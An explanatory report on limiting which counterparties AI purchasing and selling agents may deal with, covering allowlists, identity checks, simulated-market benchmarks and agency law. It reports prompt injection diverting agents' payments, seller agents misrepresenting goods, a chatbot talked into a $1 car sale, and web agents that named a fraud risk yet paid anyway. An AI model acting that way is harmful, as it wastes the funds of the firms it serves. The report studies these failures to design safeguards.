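# Restricting which counterparties an AI business agent may deal with

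## What a counterparty limit is and whom it covers

An AI business agent is software, usually built on a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots), that carries out commercial tasks for a company, such as looking for suppliers, placing orders, answering customers or paying invoices. The deployer is the company that uses the agent and is responsible for what it does. A counterparty is any outside person, company or agent that the deployer's agent trades, contracts or exchanges instructions with. A counterparty limit is a rule that sets which counterparties the agent may deal with, and on what terms.

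A counterparty limit is one of several safeguards. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between language models, lists others that surround working procurement systems: rule-based approval layers, databases for verifying costs, escalation procedures and human sign-off. Unlike with most of these, the deployer decides before the agent starts work, by settling who may receive its money. It can do this even though it cannot foresee every message the agent will read or every deal it will make.

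### From search to payment

This report uses an invented firm as its example throughout, to put costs and losses into dollars. The firm is a wholesaler whose purchasing agent places 5,000 orders a year, averaging $1,200 each, with 240 approved suppliers. That comes to $6 million a year, or about 21 orders and $25,000 for the average supplier.

Suppose the wholesaler's stock of cartons runs low. The purchasing agent searches for sellers, collects quotes, bargains, sends a purchase order, confirms delivery and pays the invoice. If the wholesaler also runs a selling agent, that agent goes through the same steps from the seller's side. At each step, one or both agents deal with someone outside the firm.

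| Step | Whom the purchasing agent meets | Whom the selling agent meets |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Suppliers and marketplaces, through the catalogues and web pages they write | A customer with an enquiry, or the customer's agent |
| Quotes and bargaining | Suppliers' sales staff or sales agents | The same enquirer, who now learns prices and terms |
| Order | The chosen supplier, who receives a commitment to buy | The buyer, who receives a commitment to deliver |
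| Delivery | The supplier and its carrier | Whoever takes the goods at the delivery address |
| Payment | The holder of the account on the invoice | The buyer's bank, card network or digital wallet |
| Returns | The supplier, who owes a credit | The customer, who wants a refund |

A single deal can involve more counterparties than the two firms in the contract. The account on an invoice may belong to someone other than the supplier, and the person at the delivery address may not be the customer who placed the order.

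Companies already have software for much of this, often as separate tools. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate company agents for finding suppliers, writing requests for proposals, comparing bids and recommending negotiating moves. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Walmart uses agents from the vendor Pactum to negotiate "tail-spend" contracts, the many small purchases, spread over thousands of suppliers, that rarely justify a human negotiator's time. In *Flowr* (2026), a design for supermarket chains, an ordering agent weighs suppliers' quality history, reliability and prices and drafts a purchase order. A second agent sends the order to the supplier, and a person reviews the order.

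Mistakes are most obviously expensive at payment, but earlier contact matters too. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) grades an agent's actions by how easily they can be undone. It rates moving funds as irreversible, contacting a third party as hard to reverse, and creating other agents or granting them credentials as "amplifying", because this expands what the system can do next. A request for a quote may reveal to a supplier how short of cartons the wholesaler is, and the wholesaler cannot take that information back. So a limit that applies only to payments does not protect against what the agent has already disclosed or agreed to.

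Risk is easier to overlook when selling because money comes in, but goods, trade credit, refunds and account data go out. Airlines have met this problem early and disagree about how to handle it. Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports that United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block unauthorised third-party agents, after seeing exposed personal information, unintended purchases and misuse of its loyalty scheme. Delta lets agents book through a customer's authenticated account and holds the customer responsible for overseeing them. Many firms will need a policy for both buying and selling because, as Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* points out, one company may both receive orders from agents and send out its own.

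### Suppliers, customers and other parties' agents

A deployer has three groups to consider: suppliers, which receive its money; customers, which receive its goods and credit; and other parties' agents, which may represent suppliers or customers. The person or company an agent acts for is called its principal. When the wholesaler's purchasing agent contacts a carton maker's sales agent, the principals are the wholesaler and the carton maker.

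An agent of this kind is not legally a separate trading partner. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, stresses that the legal principal remains a human being or an institution, however much of the work software does. It still makes sense to set separate limits for agents, because a firm can be acceptable when the software that claims to represent it is not. The wholesaler might approve the carton maker and accept price quotes from its sales agent, but refuse to take a change of bank details from that agent. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a laptop purchase in which a buyer's agent finds a merchant's agent and the two verify each other before they discuss stock or payment. Without a trustworthy directory, the buyer's agent risks connecting to a fraudulent agent or a phishing service.

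A rule that admits only known agents cannot stop those in this third group that the business doesn't recognise as agents. Some agents sign their traffic, but others work inside the customer's ordinary browser or app, where a business may be unable to tell them from the customer. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for senior managers, therefore pairs checks on agents that identify themselves with limits on the action itself, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the customer.

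The groups also grow when an agent delegates, which means passing a task, with some of the authority to do it, to another agent, company or person. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent hires an outside sourcing agent to find cartons, the sourcing agent is a counterparty, and so is anyone it deals with in the wholesaler's name.

### Lists, and the checks behind them

Most counterparty limits are lists. An allowlist contains approved counterparties, and the system refuses everyone else or sends them to a person for approval. A denylist contains barred counterparties, and the system permits everyone else. How the system treats unknown counterparties matters a good deal when a new company costs little to set up.

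In Gong's example of an allowlist, an agent that monitors financial risk needs a fresh price feed. It asks a data provider's agent for a quote, checks that the provider is on the allowlist and that the fee is below its spending cap, and pays. It attaches the receipt to its risk report so that an auditor can later connect the need, the authority, the provider and the payment.

A list of company names does not control payments by itself, because money goes to a bank account, card merchant number, web domain or digital wallet address. The payee identifier is whichever of these a payment rule compares with the list. If the wholesaler has approved a carton maker but its records have the wrong account number, the rule will allow a payment to that account and block one to the carton maker's real account.

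A deployer needs grounds for putting anyone on a list, and three kinds of checks can provide them. Know your customer (KYC) checks establish who a person or customer is and what risk they carry. Know your business (KYB) checks do the same for a company, covering its registration, owners and bank account. The most important owner to identify is the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, because a fraudster can hide behind a shell company, which is registered but has little or no business of its own. Know your agent (KYA) checks establish which agent is acting, who is responsible for it and what it is authorised to do, usually through a digital credential.

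KYA depends on KYC and KYB. Ayers argues in *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034* that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as that of the person or organisation behind it. Ayers heads Socure, which sells identity checks, and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument holds regardless, because a valid credential that leads back to a shell company identifies only the shell company. Vendors build their products accordingly. Shufti, a verification firm, links each agent to a person or business that has passed its KYC or KYB process, and *Shufti ties AI agent actions to verified owners and permissions* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the agent check as an extension of those checks, not a replacement.

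### Four questions that are easy to run together

Discussions of "trusted" agents and "verified" suppliers often mix four separate questions: who the party is, whether the deployer has approved it, whether those making the deal have the authority to make it, and whether the party will do what it agreed to do.

The company register and the bank both confirm that the carton maker is the firm it claims to be. The wholesaler may still turn it down, perhaps because it carries no liability insurance. Suppose instead that the wholesaler approves it, but only for cartons and only up to $2,000 an order. If the purchasing agent then orders $1,200 of pallet wrap from it, the purchase is unauthorised, even though the supplier is on the allowlist and the sum is ordinary. The agent could also order $1,200 of cartons, within every limit the wholesaler has set, and half of them could still arrive crushed.

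Each yes in that story was correct, and none of them guaranteed the next.

Both sides of a deal need authority to make it. The wholesaler's agent needs permission to buy, and whoever answers for the supplier needs permission to sell on those terms. Gong distinguishes capability from authority. An agent that can sign a transaction may not have permission to sign that particular one. The other party may find it hard to tell when permission is missing, because the transaction looks normal. ITPro's *Your customers just gave a bot access to their wallet* describes a hypothetical agent that buys software for a customer. The payment clears and the behavioural data are clean, but the seller does not know who authorised the agent, what it was allowed to buy or whether that permission still stands.

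One remedy is a mandate, a signed record of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy, from whom and up to what amount. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes a test of a similar arrangement by Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, and the card company Hyundai Card. Hyundai Card's agent managed a euro balance and could request currency trades. The bank's agent verified the requesting agent's identity and authority, and checked the request against a mandate signed by Hyundai Card. It could then make the trade, pass the request to a person or refuse it. The test established identity and authority in one exchange between two known firms, which is much easier than doing so with an unknown one.

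Performance is the hardest of the four to check in advance. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated trading test for agents, includes fraudulent suppliers whose deals end in overpayment, extra fees, short shipments or defective stock. Confirming a supplier's name would not by itself prevent any of these. A good record is also weaker evidence for an agent than for a person. A new model version or a new tool can change how an agent behaves while its owner and credentials stay the same, which is one reason Hsu and colleagues separate an agent's identity from its reliability. Reputation works on people partly because the person who misbehaved later faces the consequences. *Dissociative Identity* argues that language model agents lack the continuity of behaviour that this requires.

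A counterparty limit directly settles whether a party is approved. Its terms, such as "cartons only, up to $2,000", partly settle the question of authority. The limit depends on someone else having identified the party correctly, and it addresses performance only to the extent that the deployer checked the party's performance before approving it and keeps checking afterwards.

### From vendor lists to know your agent

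Long before this software existed, purchasing departments kept lists of approved vendors so that an employee could not send the firm's business to a friend. *Know Your Agent*, an essay on business compliance with the same title as Loosemore's briefing, dates the growth of "know your vendor" practice to the 2010s, when firms began monitoring suppliers continuously instead of checking them once as a legal exercise.

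Banks faced the same problem with their customers, and the law required them to address it. Ayers traces know-your-customer (KYC) checks to the 1970s and 1980s, when money began to cross borders faster than accountability could follow, while the essay on compliance puts their arrival in commercial banking in the 1990s. The standard is modest. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that US rules require procedures that let a bank form a reasonable belief that it knows each customer's true identity. Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, explains why a modest standard can still be useful. Payments pass through a small number of banks, card networks and exchanges, so controls at those points can obstruct illegal flows without catching every one. Denton suggests extending the approach to agents by requiring registration of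 the wallets they control and capping what those wallets may spend.

An approved-vendor list records a firm's own commercial choices, while banks carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks to meet a public duty. Know-your-agent (KYA) checks borrow from both. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) cites 2025 proposals by the companies Vouched and Trulioo and the writers Birch and Hoffart to give agents a public identity, a known owner and a reputation, so that counterparties could decide whether to trust them. The paper disputes that accountability requires everyone to know who stands behind an agent. It proposes concealing the principal's identity even from the company operating the agent, and releasing it only through a legal process.

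In 2026 the proposals began to turn into specifications and trials. In March Vouched gave its design to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry standards body, which announced the design's new name, KYA-OS, in *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey published in April, still found no technical standard that covered delegation from beginning to end. On 10 September Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced joint work on KYA. According to Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026), they want every agent to be traceable to a validated operator, cardholder or business, to pass common certification requirements and to remain under monitoring. Each network continues to verify agents and make decisions itself, so an agent recognised by one may not be accepted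 by the others.

The trials so far are narrow. In a live pilot by Visa and the payment software firms BILL and Billtrust, agents pay invoices that the buyer has already approved. Visa's protocol authenticates the agent, but the pilot does not cover the choice of supplier. Daly judges that such pilots are far from letting agents select vendors, negotiate terms and complete transactions independently.

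## How agents fare when they choose suppliers freely

People choose the suppliers in the payment pilots, so the pilots cannot show how an agent would choose. Researchers can test this in simulated markets, because they build the markets and know which sellers are dishonest. The most detailed of these markets is *E-Commerce Bench*, which a team mostly from Alibaba released in August 2026.

### A simulated year among 576 suppliers

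In each run, an agent starts a simulated year with ¥100,000 and operates up to four online shops. It picks products, bargains with suppliers by chat, sets prices, ships orders and handles returns, aiming to finish the year with as much money as possible. Of the 576 suppliers it can buy from, 152 (about one in four) run scams and the rest are honest. A supplier search returns names, contact details and product categories, but no ratings or other signs of honesty. The agent has no allowlist or colleague to consult.

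Fixed rules set each supplier's prices and concessions, and a language model only puts them into words. A persuasive agent therefore cannot talk a supplier below its minimum price, and all agents face the same market. Eighteen models each ran the year five times.

The researchers measure fraud with BadSpend%, the share of an agent's order spending that went to fraudulent suppliers, averaged over its five years. If an agent spread its spending evenly over the supplier list, the figure would be about 26%. All 18 models did better than that, but half of them still sent more than 9% of their money to suppliers that cheated them. Seven of the models show the range:

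| Model | BadSpend% | Average paid to fraudulent suppliers per year | Average assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.12% | ¥400 | ¥259,000 |
| GLM 5.2 (high reasoning setting) | 1.99% | ¥10,600 | ¥301,000 |
| Fable 5 | 3.46% | ¥49,700 | ¥805,000 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 6.13% | ¥57,800 | ¥416,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.48% | ¥689,100 | ¥1,431,000 |
| GLM 5.2 (maximum reasoning setting) | 19.68% | ¥46,900 | ¥115,000 |
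| Qwen3.5-Plus | 20.11% | ¥13,100 | ¥1,100 |

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. This is possible because BadSpend% counts what an agent pays to fraudulent suppliers rather than what it loses to them. When a supplier ships 65 cartons against an order for 100, the buyer loses the price of 35, but the measure includes the price of all 100. A deployer can therefore learn little from good year-end results about whom the agent has been paying.

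If the wholesaler let its purchasing agent choose suppliers freely in this market with its $6 million budget, about $7,000 a year would go to fraudulent suppliers at Claude Opus 4.7's rate, and $1.2 million at Qwen3.5-Plus's. The researchers chose the one-in-four fraud rate themselves, so these sums are not forecasts, but they show how much the amount lost to fraud depends on the model.

### Scams the agent can read and scams it cannot

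Each fraudulent supplier runs one of five scams. In three of them, the supplier deceives the agent during the negotiation by demanding a ¥1,000 membership fee for member prices that never arrive, promising a steep discount on the next order, or inventing a deadline. These suppliers' minimum prices are also 22% higher on average than those of honest suppliers. The sales talk and the small price cuts are both clues for an agent that bargains for a few rounds. These suppliers lowered their price by 0.8% to 1.7% of the product's market price with each counter-offer, while honest ones lowered theirs by 3.9% to 9.9%. Agents paid the membership fee, the crudest of these scams, only three times in 90 runs.

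The other two scams begin after the order. One kind of supplier ships only 60% to 70% of the goods. The other ships defective stock, and customers return at least 40% of it. Both quote honest prices and make concessions at a rate within the range of honest suppliers. The researchers instructed the language model that plays these suppliers to act like an ordinary professional supplier and give no hint of the scam. The agent therefore can't detect the fraud from the conversation, and it has already paid by the time the goods arrive. Suppliers of defective stock received 53.4% of all the money paid to fraudulent suppliers, and those that delivered short received the next largest share.

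To avoid these losses, even a model that reads messages more shrewdly would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as other buyers' experience or a small trial order.

Claude Opus 4.7 placed only one order with a fraudulent supplier in five simulated years. Like every other model, it contacted fraudulent suppliers roughly in proportion to their number, but it ordered from only 4.0% of those it contacted, against 31.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This may not reflect good judgement, because the records do not show why an agent dropped a conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 was also the toughest bargainer of the 18 models and placed about 74 orders a year, compared with 282 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that buys little and walks away from stubborn sellers will avoid some fraudulent suppliers without recognising them as fraudulent.

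### Going back to a supplier that cheats

The agents mostly failed to avoid suppliers that had already cheated them. Of their 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 (83%) involved a supplier and product that the agent dealt with more than once in the same run. That count includes the first deal in each series, so fewer than 943 were repeat deals. The counts in *E-Commerce Bench* imply that the share for honest suppliers was about 91%, which is not much higher.

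Part of the reason is that the simulated market gives weak feedback. In one run, GPT-5.5 ordered 150 packs of ibuprofen from Vertex Supply, and 103 arrived six days later. The arrival notice gave the number delivered but not the number ordered, and the agent never compared the two, which ordinary stock-control software could have done.

Defective goods are harder to trace. The warehouse pools identical products from different suppliers, so good stock from one supplier dilutes the return rate of bad stock from another. Returns also take time, so an agent can check them too early. In the same run, GPT-5.5 bought 12 smartphones from the supplier Crystal Direct and checked for returns before it reordered. It found none, but it had sold only four phones, and customers take three to seven days to send one back. The agent told the supplier that its phones had a "clean return history" and ordered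 20 more at a higher price. Ten days later, customers were returning half of the units sold.

Screening also got worse as the year went on. For 17 of the 18 models, deals with fraudulent suppliers made up a larger share of completed negotiations in the second half of the year than in the first. The researchers do not isolate a cause. Forgetting may contribute, because the system deletes the oldest messages when the transcript grows too long, and agents devoted only 2.1% of their actions to the notebook that survives these deletions. Turnover may also contribute, because every supplier closes after 10 to 20 orders, so an agent that found good suppliers in spring may have to find new ones by autumn. A deployer that monitored its agent only for the first few weeks would have missed this decline.

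The ranking of individual models is less reliable than these general patterns. For 15 of the 18 models, the standard deviation of BadSpend% across the five runs is larger than the average, so a few large orders can move a model several places. The gap between the two GLM 5.2 settings may be partly luck. Alibaba's team also ranks its own Qwen models, and reports that Qwen3.8-Max-Preview earned the most among models whose parameters are public. However, the team published its code, and its own Qwen3.5-Plus came last on both earnings and fraud. A larger limitation is that the agents, unlike ordinary businesses, had no company register, references or customer reviews to consult, so the benchmark measures judgement based almost entirely on conversation and experience.

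### When the warning is on the page

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether web agents, which operate a browser on a user's behalf, would do better if the signs of fraud were always visible before they paid. The paper describes a real case from 2026 in which a sponsored Google result for a television on wheels led to a fake shop using the name of the supermarket chain Aldi. An agent that searched for the product would have seen the same advertisement.

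Scam sites disappear quickly and are unsafe to test on, so the researchers rebuilt 363 reported scam sites, in 26 languages, along with 53 legitimate sites for comparison. An agent starts on one of the sites with an ordinary request, such as booking a rental. Every scam site displays a clear sign of fraud before the last step. About half of the collected scam pages already had one, at least in part, and the researchers added one to the rest. They count an agent as deceived if it takes the last step, even if it expresses doubts.

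The six models fell for between 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of the scam sites. Agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet. The payment rate matters more for a purchasing agent, because its job is to pay people.

In 220 of the 492 deceptions, the agent named a specific risk and then went ahead anyway. One agent questioned a $150 deposit that would go to a private owner and would not count towards the rent, then paid it. Most of the deceived agents that expressed concern gave the user's request as their reason for continuing, and some treated a spending limit as consent to unexpected fees. Similarly, if the wholesaler set a $2,000 cap to limit the damage from a bad order, its agent might read the cap as permission to pay any charge below that amount.

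When the researchers asked the agents directly whether a site was a scam, instead of giving them a task, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites and 95% of those that had deceived them. Wu and colleagues caution that the two experiments used different instructions, so an agent may not have noticed the same risk while making a booking. Adding one sentence to the request, warning that some websites may be scams, cut deception by 24 percentage points in the three models they retested, but it also reduced completed tasks on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling agents that the payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

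These agents also did little investigating. They visited an "about", terms, reviews or contact page in only 13 of the 492 runs in which they were deceived. When the researchers explicitly allowed two of the models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 runs. If a deployer gives its agent access to a company register and lets it decide when to look, the agent may never look, so the deployer's software should run the check itself.

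The deception rates apply only to encounters with a scam site, and most purchases involve no such encounter. The study has no human comparison group, and most of its tasks are consumer tasks. The test is also easier than real life in one respect, because some real scams show nothing suspicious until after payment.

### Fake credentials and fast replies

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment at Microsoft, looked at how sellers might influence an agent's choice among many businesses. In its simulated market, customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, question the businesses' agents and pay for an order. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

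To test manipulation, the researchers gave some businesses misleading descriptions, including fake awards and certificates, made-up reviews, scare stories about competitors, and prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the agent. They measured the average number of payments to the manipulative businesses, which could be at most three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average mostly stayed below 1.0, but reached 1.6 when the injected text claimed that competing restaurants were under investigation or closed for contamination. Prompt injection often diverted every payment by GPT-4o and two small open models. Fake credentials and reviews also won extra payments from the two small models.

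Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date. The experiment is still useful because it found a second weakness, unrelated to gullibility. Agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been hard to manipulate, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A dishonest supplier could win such an agent's business without forged certificates by replying before the honest suppliers.

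A wider choice did not help either. When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. An agent that is free to choose among hundreds of suppliers may really be choosing among the few it happens to contact, and may settle on the first to reply.

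The dishonest party may also be an agent. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online market in which GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers. Sellers decided what quality to produce and what quality to advertise, and buyers learned the truth only after paying. When ratings were the only safeguard, the selling agents exploited them and misrepresented their goods. Deception fell when sellers could back a claim with a deposit they would forfeit if a buyer proved the claim false. Ratings in this market appear after a delay, so the first buyers see none. The wholesaler's agent would likewise have no ratings to consult when dealing with a new supplier.

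### How far to rely on the agent's judgement

All of these results come from simulations or rebuilt websites. Companies have also tried agents in real shops. Bansal and colleagues cite Project Vend, in which Anthropic tested whether its model Claude could run a small shop. Such trials can reveal failures that no simulation includes, but they cannot easily produce a figure like BadSpend%, because nobody running a real shop knows in advance which suppliers are dishonest, and some frauds are never discovered.

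The simulations give deployers a reason to keep using the agent's judgement. Every model in *E-Commerce Bench* did better than indiscriminate buying, and the agents that Wu and colleagues tested were very good at spotting scams when that was their only task. So it makes sense to have an agent assess a new supplier before the purchase begins, preferably in a separate session with no order to complete. The wholesaler could have one agent assess a carton maker's website and correspondence, and let the purchasing agent buy only after someone has dealt with the findings.

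That would still not stop suppliers that do nothing wrong until they have been paid. To guard against them, the wholesaler needs records that do not depend on the agent's memory: what it ordered, what arrived, what customers returned and which supplier delivered it. It also needs a rule against placing a second order with a supplier until the records for the first are complete. On an average order of $1,200, a supplier that ships only 65% of the goods costs the wholesaler $420. The same shortfall would cost $8,820 over the 21 orders that an average supplier receives in a year.

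## Choosing the kind of limit

Waiting for the records of a first order before placing a second limits what a dishonest supplier can take, but someone still has to decide which suppliers get a first order. A deployer can do this in five main ways, which run roughly from tightest to loosest:

| Limit | What it stops | What it lets through | Upkeep | Business it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named allowlist | Every party that nobody has approved | An approved supplier that starts to cheat | High: each new supplier or changed bank account needs an edit | Firms with regular suppliers or large orders |
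| Approved categories | Purchases outside the agent's job | Dishonest sellers in the right category | Low: someone defines the categories and corrects misfiled sellers | Many small purchases from changing sellers, such as data services |
| Tiers with a cap per counterparty | A large loss to any one party | Small losses, repeated across many parties | Moderate: running totals, and decisions to move parties between tiers | Firms that often try new suppliers |
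| Human approval of each new party | Parties that look wrong to the approver | Parties that look right, and whatever they do later | Grows with the number of new parties | Firms that meet few new parties |
| Denylist | Parties already known to be bad | Everyone else, including a barred firm under a new name | Constant additions | Sales to the public, or an extra layer beneath another limit |

*The Minimum Viable Permission Model for an AI Agent's Finances*, a guide from ATXP, which sells payment controls for agents, recommends categories for most software developers. It reserves named lists for expensive purchases and regulated industries because they take the most work to maintain. Using categories is reasonable for an agent that buys small amounts of data from many services. It would protect the wholesaler much less, because a fraudulent carton maker would still fit an allowed category.

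A cap per counterparty doesn't limit the total paid to all counterparties. If each new supplier may receive $500, a fraudster with 50 shell companies could take $25,000, so the deployer also needs a cap on total payments to new suppliers. Caps should cover a period as well as a single order. Otherwise, an agent with a $2,000 limit per order can buy $4,000 of cartons in two orders.

Human approval is one of the looser limits because once a person approves a counterparty, the agent may order any amount from it. An approver with a long queue may also say yes too easily. Approval works better as a way to decide which counterparties go on a list than as the only limit.

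### Suppliers, customers and outside agents

A named allowlist suits the wholesaler's purchasing because all $6 million of its spending already goes to 240 known firms. The wholesaler will miss some cheaper offers from other firms, but it can admit promising newcomers through a trial tier.

The selling agent cannot work this way, since a seller rarely knows its next customer's name. It can instead limit what a stranger may obtain:

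- By product: the agent sells cartons to anyone but refers orders for industrial solvents to a person.
- By region: it sells only where the wholesaler can deliver, insure the goods and pursue a debt.
- By order size: it refers an unusually large first order to a person.
- By credit: it asks new customers to pay in advance and caps what established ones may owe.

Credit usually matters most. The wholesaler risks little when a customer pays by bank transfer before dispatch, but the same customer on 30-day terms could disappear with $1,200 of goods. Card payments fall in between because the cardholder can dispute the charge. The selling agent also needs a minimum price, since none of these limits would stop it from selling a pallet of cartons for a dollar. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* describes a customer who persuaded a General Motors dealer's chatbot to accept $1 for a new car.

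The deployer can limit outside agents action by action. Help Net Security gives the example of a bank that lets customers' agents view balances and pay approved billers, but requires a further check before they pay anyone new. A seller can also refuse an agent altogether. In March 2026 a US federal court issued a preliminary injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI shopping agent. According to Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction*, the court held that a user's permission does not override a merchant's express prohibition. Though preliminary, the ruling gives sellers a reason to state in their terms which agents they exclude.

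### When a seller may refuse a customer

Competition law leaves most firms free to choose their customers. The US Supreme Court recognised this freedom in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) for a business that acts independently and does not aim to create a monopoly. If a firm agrees with its competitors to refuse the same customer, the agreement can be an illegal boycott. In the European Union, a dominant firm's refusal to supply can also be illegal, as an abuse of its position.

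Discrimination law limits the reasons a business can have for refusing a counterparty. In the United States, Section 1981 of the civil rights statutes forbids racial discrimination in making contracts, including contracts between businesses. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, including trade credit, on grounds such as race, religion, sex and national origin. A business that is refused trade credit can ask for the reasons in writing, so the selling agent has to record them when it refuses.

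Under the UK's Equality Act, a limit that never mentions a protected group can still be unlawful if it puts that group at a particular disadvantage and the seller cannot justify it. Refusing orders from certain postcodes might have this effect. In the European Union, the Geo-blocking Regulation restricts sellers from turning away customers because of where they live or are established. It protects consumers, as well as businesses that buy for their own use. Sellers need not deliver everywhere, but a customer from a country they do not deliver to may generally order to an address in a country they do. The wholesaler should therefore base its region limit on the delivery address, not on the customer's nationality or home country.

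### When an internal limit does not undo a contract

Suppose the purchasing agent emails an unapproved carton maker and accepts its $1,200 quote for printed cartons. The payment software blocks the payment because the carton maker is not on the allowlist. By then the carton maker has printed the cartons, and the wholesaler may owe it the money anyway.

Agency law governs when one person's acts bind another. It distinguishes actual authority, which is what the principal has allowed the agent to do, from apparent authority, which is what an outsider reasonably believes the principal has allowed. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) takes the US rule from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of court decisions. The outsider's belief must be reasonable and traceable to something the principal said or did. If so, the contract binds the principal even though the agent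 exceeded its instructions.

Open Casebook illustrates this with a petrol station owner who tells an attendant, Paul, not to sell air fresheners, then tells a customer that Paul can help with anything she needs. If Paul sells her two air fresheners, the sale probably binds the owner, but a sale of the station and its land probably would not, because no reasonable customer would think an attendant could make it. A stranger who puts on the station's uniform and signs a contract does not bind the owner, since the owner did nothing to make him look authorised.

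English courts apply a similar test. In *Logix Aero v Siam Aero* (2025), the buyer of aircraft engines paid a fraudster instead of the seller. Hill Dickinson's *Court finds fraudster did not have apparent authority to contract* (2025) reports that the fraudster had no apparent authority, because apparent authority requires a representation by the principal. An impostor who uses the wholesaler's name would not normally bind the wholesaler either. The wholesaler's own agent is different, because the wholesaler gave it a company email address and assigned it to deal with suppliers.

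An internal rule may do little to protect a company, as *Ion Surety v SPME* (2026) shows. SPME argued that the employee who signed an indemnity for it had no authority to do so. The court found that he had actual authority, and that his apparent authority would have been enough without it. The court did not need the second finding to reach its result, but based it on established cases. The Legal 500's *Who Can Bind Your Business?* (2026) concludes from the case that internal limits do not necessarily protect a company in its dealings with outsiders.

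### How the rule applies to AI agents

These cases are harder to apply to software because the agent in agency law is normally a person. Powell notes that the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents in the common-law sense. *Governing the autonomous enterprise*, a guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, says that apparent authority applies "identically" to AI agents, but the scholarship does not support that degree of certainty.

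Treating the software as only a tool does not free the deployer from responsibility, because the software's acts may then count as the deployer's own, and the deployer cannot blame a disobedient representative. Air Canada similarly tried to avoid liability after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument, though the case concerned a misleading statement, not a purchase from an unapproved supplier.

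A Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, came closer to the problem of an unwanted deal. Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform cancelled the trades as a mistake. The courts looked at what the programmer knew, because the programs had done exactly what their code required. That reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, whose programmer may not have foreseen the particular deal.

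Gilbert + Tobin describe two scholarly proposals for filling the gap. Scholz would treat software as a "constructive agent", so that courts could borrow from agency law without treating the software as a person. Oliver would treat anyone who sets up a contracting program as making an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program offers. A hidden allowlist would help the deployer even less under Oliver's approach, because the offer would appear open to everyone. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying agency law directly. They use it to identify harms to prevent, and rely on software interfaces to restrict what an agent can do.

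Legislation partly settles whether an agent's transactions bind the business using it. Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that agents can probably make binding transactions under it without human review. In 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting for countries to enact. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system, even if the outcome was unexpected.

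An exception in an optional article prevents the other party from relying on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The wholesaler might struggle to meet the first condition. It knows that language models sometimes ignore instructions, so a court could find that it should have expected an order to an unapproved supplier.

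### Giving outsiders notice

Notice helps under both approaches. A carton maker that knows the agent cannot commit the wholesaler cannot reasonably believe that it can. Under the optional article, the notice is evidence of what the carton maker knew.

With regular suppliers, the wholesaler can put the limit in a contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft clauses for this, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted. The parties can name the permitted systems in an annex and state what each may do. They can also agree that anything a system does beyond that does not bind its user. In one version, the contract stands unless the user objects promptly, so the wholesaler would need to check its agent's orders every day or so.

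These clauses bind only suppliers that have signed them, and the unapproved carton maker has not. For strangers, the notice has to be in the agent's messages. Thoughtworks recommends a disclaimer such as "subject to human validation" and a modest job title, since a "VP of Procurement" appears to have more authority than a "Junior Clerk". The wholesaler's software could add this to every message:

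> This automated assistant can request quotes. It cannot accept them. Only a numbered purchase order from our ordering system commits us to buy.

If the ordering system issues numbers only for listed suppliers, a stranger can tell whether an order is valid without seeing the list.

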